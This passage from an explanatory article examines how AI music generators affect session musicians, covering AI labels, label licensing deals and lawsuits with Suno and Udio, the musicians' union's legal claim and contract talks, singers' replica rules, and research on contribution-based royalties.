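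Labels for fully AI-generated tracks wouldn't reveal this. According to ProMarket, the European Union's AI Act doesn't require a label on AI-generated lyrics or backing music if a person keeps final control over the whole process. A song with a human singer and a generated band could appear without an AI label. Most respondents to Deezer's survey also wanted labels on AI-assisted music, but a label that covers everything from noise removal to a complete generated band would give them little information about who lost work.

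Session players would benefit more from credits that list who played each instrument and which parts were AI-generated. The piano experiment suggests that some listeners would value that information. Until listeners have it, the producer decides whether a human drummer is worth the fee, much as record labels did when the Wrecking Crew played uncredited on other bands' records.

Audiences for production music may never see a label saying whether it was made by a person or by AI, even if the label is reliable. Viewers of a fast-food commercial don't see music credits, and a café's customers don't choose its playlist. The buyer may want human-made music for legal reasons, but will pay extra for its effect on the audience only if that effect shows up in sales. Advertisers can test this directly. *Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response* (2026), a bachelor's thesis,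 describes a real advertising test that compared songs by the share of viewers who clicked on the advert. If a generated song gets as many clicks as a commissioned one, an advertiser has little reason to hire musicians, even if most of those viewers would say in a survey that they prefer human-made music.

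## Contracts and lawsuits over AI licensing money

Session players may also have a claim on money from recordings they have already made. AI companies train their models on these recordings, and since late 2025 some record labels have charged them for it. The labels receive the money first, and contracts largely decide who else gets a share. Session players appear to have received nothing from these deals so far.

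### What the labels have licensed

Universal, Warner and Sony sued Suno and Udio for copyright infringement in June 2024. Two of them have since settled at least one of their cases, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*:

| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled and licensed, October 2025 | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |
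| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

All three major labels have also licensed their music to Klay, a startup whose users will be able to remake songs with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025).

The labels haven't published the prices. Universal announced a "compensatory legal settlement" with Udio and licences for a new platform, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. So Udio seems to be paying for both past copying and future use.

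Warner said its Suno deal would give artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*. The list omits instrumental performances, so the deal promises session guitarists very little. Complete Music Update (2026) reported that the major labels planned to ask artists' permission mainly for voice clones and mash-ups, and to include everyone in general training by default. It expected the labels to decide artists' AI royalties on their own and to offer session musicians no payment. Some artists and songwriters learned by letter that their work was already part of an AI licence, according to The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026).

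The value of these licences depends partly on the courts. If training a model on recordings is fair use, an exception to American copyright, AI companies don't need to pay for it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against an AI company that had copied protected material for its training data (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). That case was about a legal research tool, so Suno can argue that a music generator is different, but the ruling should strengthen the labels' position.

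Universal and Sony sued Suno a second time in September over another 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American law generally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for deliberate infringement. If the labels won on every recording and each counted as a separate work, Suno would owe between about $45 million and $9 billion.

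### Why a session player may receive nothing

A label that pays a session player a flat fee normally owns the recording and can license it without asking the player. A royalty contract may entitle the featured artist to part of the licence money, but the session player has no such contract. The 5% share that American law gives session players and backing singers applies to internet and satellite radio, not to AI training.

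Article 21(a) of the union contract, the *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*, covers "new use", in which a label uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". It applies to records made under the union's contracts since January 1954. The label must pay the players what they would have earned if they had originally made the recording for the new purpose, at the rates in the union agreement that covers that purpose.

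Suppose a label licenses a 1975 song to a film, and each of the four musicians who played on it would earn $400 under the union's current film agreement. The label then owes them a total of $1,600. For some uses, such as video games, the contract instead gives the musicians a percentage of the label's licensing revenue.

The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that this contract covers thousands of the recordings that Universal and Warner licensed to AI companies. Sessions outside the contract don't qualify. The contract covers instrumental musicians, leaders, contractors, copyists, orchestrators and arrangers, but not recording engineers. An engineer would therefore receive nothing from a union victory, even if a model learned a drum sound from her recording.

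### The union's lawsuit

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026. Its amended complaint of July 24 names Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records. The union says the labels have not paid the players or told it which recordings they licensed, to whom and for what purpose. It argues that they must do both because AI training is a new use of the recordings.

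Universal replied that Article 21(a) sets no rate itself and only uses the rate in another union agreement. Universal says it owes nothing because no union agreement covers AI. The union's lawyer conceded part of this argument at a hearing on July 21, telling Judge Edgardo Ramos that the contract sets no rate for AI and that no other union agreement covers it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*.

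The judge asked Universal why it shouldn't pay the music's authors. Universal's lawyer agreed with the judge's summary that the company wasn't saying the musicians deserved nothing, only that the two sides had to negotiate the amount. The judge also compared the dispute to the one over rap sampling, which he said unions, artists and labels had eventually settled through negotiation.

Warner makes much the same argument. It adds that Suno and Udio didn't exist when the parties signed the current contract in March 2023, and accuses the union of suing to gain an advantage in contract talks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*. The date alone is a weak objection, because a clause about purposes the contract doesn't cover is most useful for purposes nobody foresaw. The missing rate is a much bigger problem for the union.

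The union offers two ways to find a rate. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, one is to use the contract's existing rates for sampling, which cover encoding part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. But a generator doesn't normally play back pieces of the recordings it learned from. Sampling is a closer match for Udio's planned service, reportedly called Starstruck, which would let fans remix or cover particular recordings by artists who have agreed to take part.

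The union also argues that existing streaming or film rates could apply when someone streams an AI-generated track or uses it in a film. This argument works better against Warner, which has licensed Suno, than against Universal, which has licensed Udio, because Udio's users can no longer download their tracks.

Both sides can also use the history of the video game rate. Warner's lawyer told the court that the rate came out of a dispute over whether any union agreement applied to video game licences. The union says this shows that what the clause covered was open to argument before anyone had agreed a rate. But the parties ended that dispute by bargaining, as Warner wants to do now.

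The union's demand for information looks stronger than its demand for money, because a label can name the recordings it licensed without knowing what it owes for them. Warner says it has no duty to name them when no union agreement covers the use. The union replies that, under that rule, a label could escape its duty to report licences by never reporting one.

The judge has paused the exchange of evidence, and the last written arguments on the labels' requests to dismiss the case were due on September 11. He does not appear to have ruled by early December. According to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026), the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts and list every recording they handed over if he lets the case go ahead. That information would help the union in its contract talks even if it later lost its claim for payment.

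Some performers are suing Suno themselves. In November 2026, the Chicks and 15 other artists joined a class action by Jason Isbell and David Lowery over the alleged use of their voices and likenesses without permission, and the judge refused to dismiss it (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). *Human Made, Human Paid* (The Trichordist, 2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, argues that a label can't license these personal rights merely because it owns a recording, and that they could extend to a distinctive instrumental technique. But a famous singer would have a far easier case than a session bassist whose playing few listeners could identify.

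### The contract talks

The American Federation of Musicians has been negotiating a new *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records since March 2026. By the summer, the two sides had exchanged proposals on AI pay. In October the union launched a public campaign, and its campaign page, *Human Made Human Paid*, listed November 3 as the date talks would resume. Neither side appears to have announced a deal by early December.

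*AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) describes the union's demands for consent, credit and compensation. Musicians could refuse to let an AI company train on their performances. If the company did train on them, the musicians would be named and receive a share of the licence money. The union hasn't made public some details that would determine how strong these rights are, such as whether a label would have to withdraw a whole recording if one of its 20 players refused.

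*Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026), an article in the magazine of the union's New York branch, argues that musicians have collective leverage because AI companies need enormous collections of recordings. The companies do need them, but the labels already have those recordings. During the recording ban of the 1940s, the union could withhold new recordings that the labels needed. Musicians who stopped recording today couldn't take back what the labels have already licensed.

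### AI clauses already in force

Film and television musicians got AI terms in a tentative agreement with the studios in 2024. AFM Local 47's *AFM Secures Tentative Agreement with AMPTP, Delivering Historic Wins for Musicians* announced "critical guardrails against the misuse of AI" and better payments from streaming. The announcement doesn't specify what the guardrails prohibit or what a studio has to pay, because the union withheld the details until members could vote.

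The singers' contract is more specific. It distinguishes a digital replica, which imitates a particular singer, from a purely synthetic voice, which doesn't belong to anyone. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents singers and actors, summarizes the contract in *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025).

| What the label does | What it pays | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a track with a replica of a session singer | At least three "sides" per project | The singer |
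| Releases a track with a replica of a royalty artist | Whatever the artist's royalty agreement provides | The artist |
| Releases a track with a purely synthetic voice | The streaming payments it would owe if a person had sung | A union fund, the Sound Recordings Distribution Fund |
| Licenses that synthetic track for another medium | An amount it must negotiate with the union | Depends on the negotiation |

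A side is a unit of pay that corresponds roughly to one song. If the minimum were $150 a side, a replica would cost the label at least $450 per project. For a single song, that is three times what the singer would earn by performing it. For a ten-song album, it is less than a third of the $1,500 she would earn by singing every track, so the minimum alone doesn't discourage a label from using the replica on longer projects.

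Her right to refuse protects her more. The label needs her written consent for each project, so she can hold out for more than the minimum. The consent must be in a separate document that describes the intended use in reasonable detail. If the label records her to build the replica, it must give her at least 48 hours' notice and pay her for the session.

A singer who loses work to a purely synthetic voice can't block its use, because the label isn't copying her and doesn't need her permission. The payment goes into the fund, and she has no claim to the fee she would have earned. But because the clause still requires the label to make the streaming payments, the label saves only what it would have paid for the session.

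These rules bind only labels that have signed the contract, so a songwriter who uses Suno instead of hiring a demo singer owes the fund nothing. The contract expires on December 31, 2026, so its terms may soon change.

### Paying creators by their contribution

The unions mostly want labels to share licence money with performers. A more ambitious idea is to estimate how much each musician's recordings contributed to a model's output and pay accordingly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out when this would make sense. In their model, an AI company pays each creator

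fixed fee + royalty rate × estimated contribution × revenue

In principle, the company could measure a creator's contribution by retraining the model without that creator's catalogue and seeing how much worse it performs. Repeating this for thousands of catalogues is impractical, so the company has to use an estimate that takes less computation but contains errors.

With a royalty, those errors make a musician's income vary. A pianist whose music contributed equally in March and April might get $900 one month and $100 the next. Most people prefer a steady income, so the company would have to offer her a higher fixed fee to make up for the risk. The worse the estimate, the more the company spends compensating her for that risk instead of rewarding her contribution.

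Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of the estimate by its informativeness, which is how much the true contribution rises on average when the estimate rises by one unit. It is normally between 0, for a useless estimate, and 1, for one the company can take at face value. Their recommended royalty rate is

informativeness ÷ the creator's aversion to risk

with a maximum of 1. Under their standard assumptions about errors, informativeness equals s ÷ (1 + s), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variation in true contributions divided by the variation due to error. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula gives:

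| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| No error | 1.00 | 50% |

To test how accurate current estimates are, the researchers trained an audio generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained it 22 more times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the measured effect of each omission with the estimates from two methods that need less computation. The typical signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05, as in the table's first row. At most one artist's estimates were accurate enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. In a second test, with 100 artists and a model that generates notes instead of audio, no artist's estimates were accurate enough.

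The two audio methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. For six of the 22 artists, one method gave higher scores when the true contribution was lower. A company that based royalties on such scores would pay some musicians more for contributing less. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve by a factor of 25 to 40 to recover half of what is lost through inaccurate estimates. They used small models that they could retrain, so the exact numbers may not apply to Suno or Udio.

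Better estimates alone wouldn't lead to royalties. In the same model, a company that cares only about profit always chooses a fixed fee, because it has to compensate creators for any risk they bear. The recommended royalty results only if someone, such as a regulator, also wants creators' pay to reflect their contributions.

The fixed fee also shrinks as the generator displaces more musicians, because the company has to offer each creator only enough to make licensing as attractive as refusing. Suppose a pianist would earn $1,000 a month without a licence. If the company trains on other pianists and its generated tracks take half her listeners, she would earn only $500 by refusing, so the company can offer her about half as much as before.

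Even perfect estimates might not help session players. Zhang and colleagues assume that each creator controls a separate catalogue, and they count a label as a creator. A drummer who played on records by 50 artists controls none of their catalogues. The AI company would pay the labels, and the drummer would need a contract for a share.

### Old recordings and new sessions

A union victory could bring session players a meaningful sum, but perhaps a small one compared with the pay they have lost. Zhang and colleagues cite annual revenue of $300 million for Suno. If Suno paid half of that for the use of recordings, and session players and backing singers got 5% between them, as they do from internet radio, they would share $7.5 million a year, or more if AI companies' earnings grew. Session wages in Los Angeles alone fell by about $34.5 million a year over the 15 years to 2013. Houghton writes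 that the major labels could make billions each from AI deals and lawsuits, but he doesn't explain how he reached that figure.

The money would also go to different people from those who could lose work. A drummer with 30 years of hits could receive payments for his old recordings, whether or not anyone still hires him. A drummer who is just starting out needs the demo sessions that generators can replace, but she has no old recordings to license.

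Licence fees would do little to deter producers from using generated music. If Suno paid the labels a lump sum, each additional track would cost it no more than before. Even if it added a $1 royalty to every download, a Pro subscriber would pay $1.50 instead of 50 cents, while a single session player might charge $300.

A contract can protect future work directly, as Broadway's did by requiring a minimum number of musicians in the pit. The union isn't asking the labels for anything similar. Of its three demands, consent is the most likely to affect future sessions, because generators might get worse if enough musicians refused to let companies train on their recordings. But Suno could still license music from labels that haven't signed the union's contract, and its users could stop hiring session guitarists for demos even if its imitation of them is imperfect.
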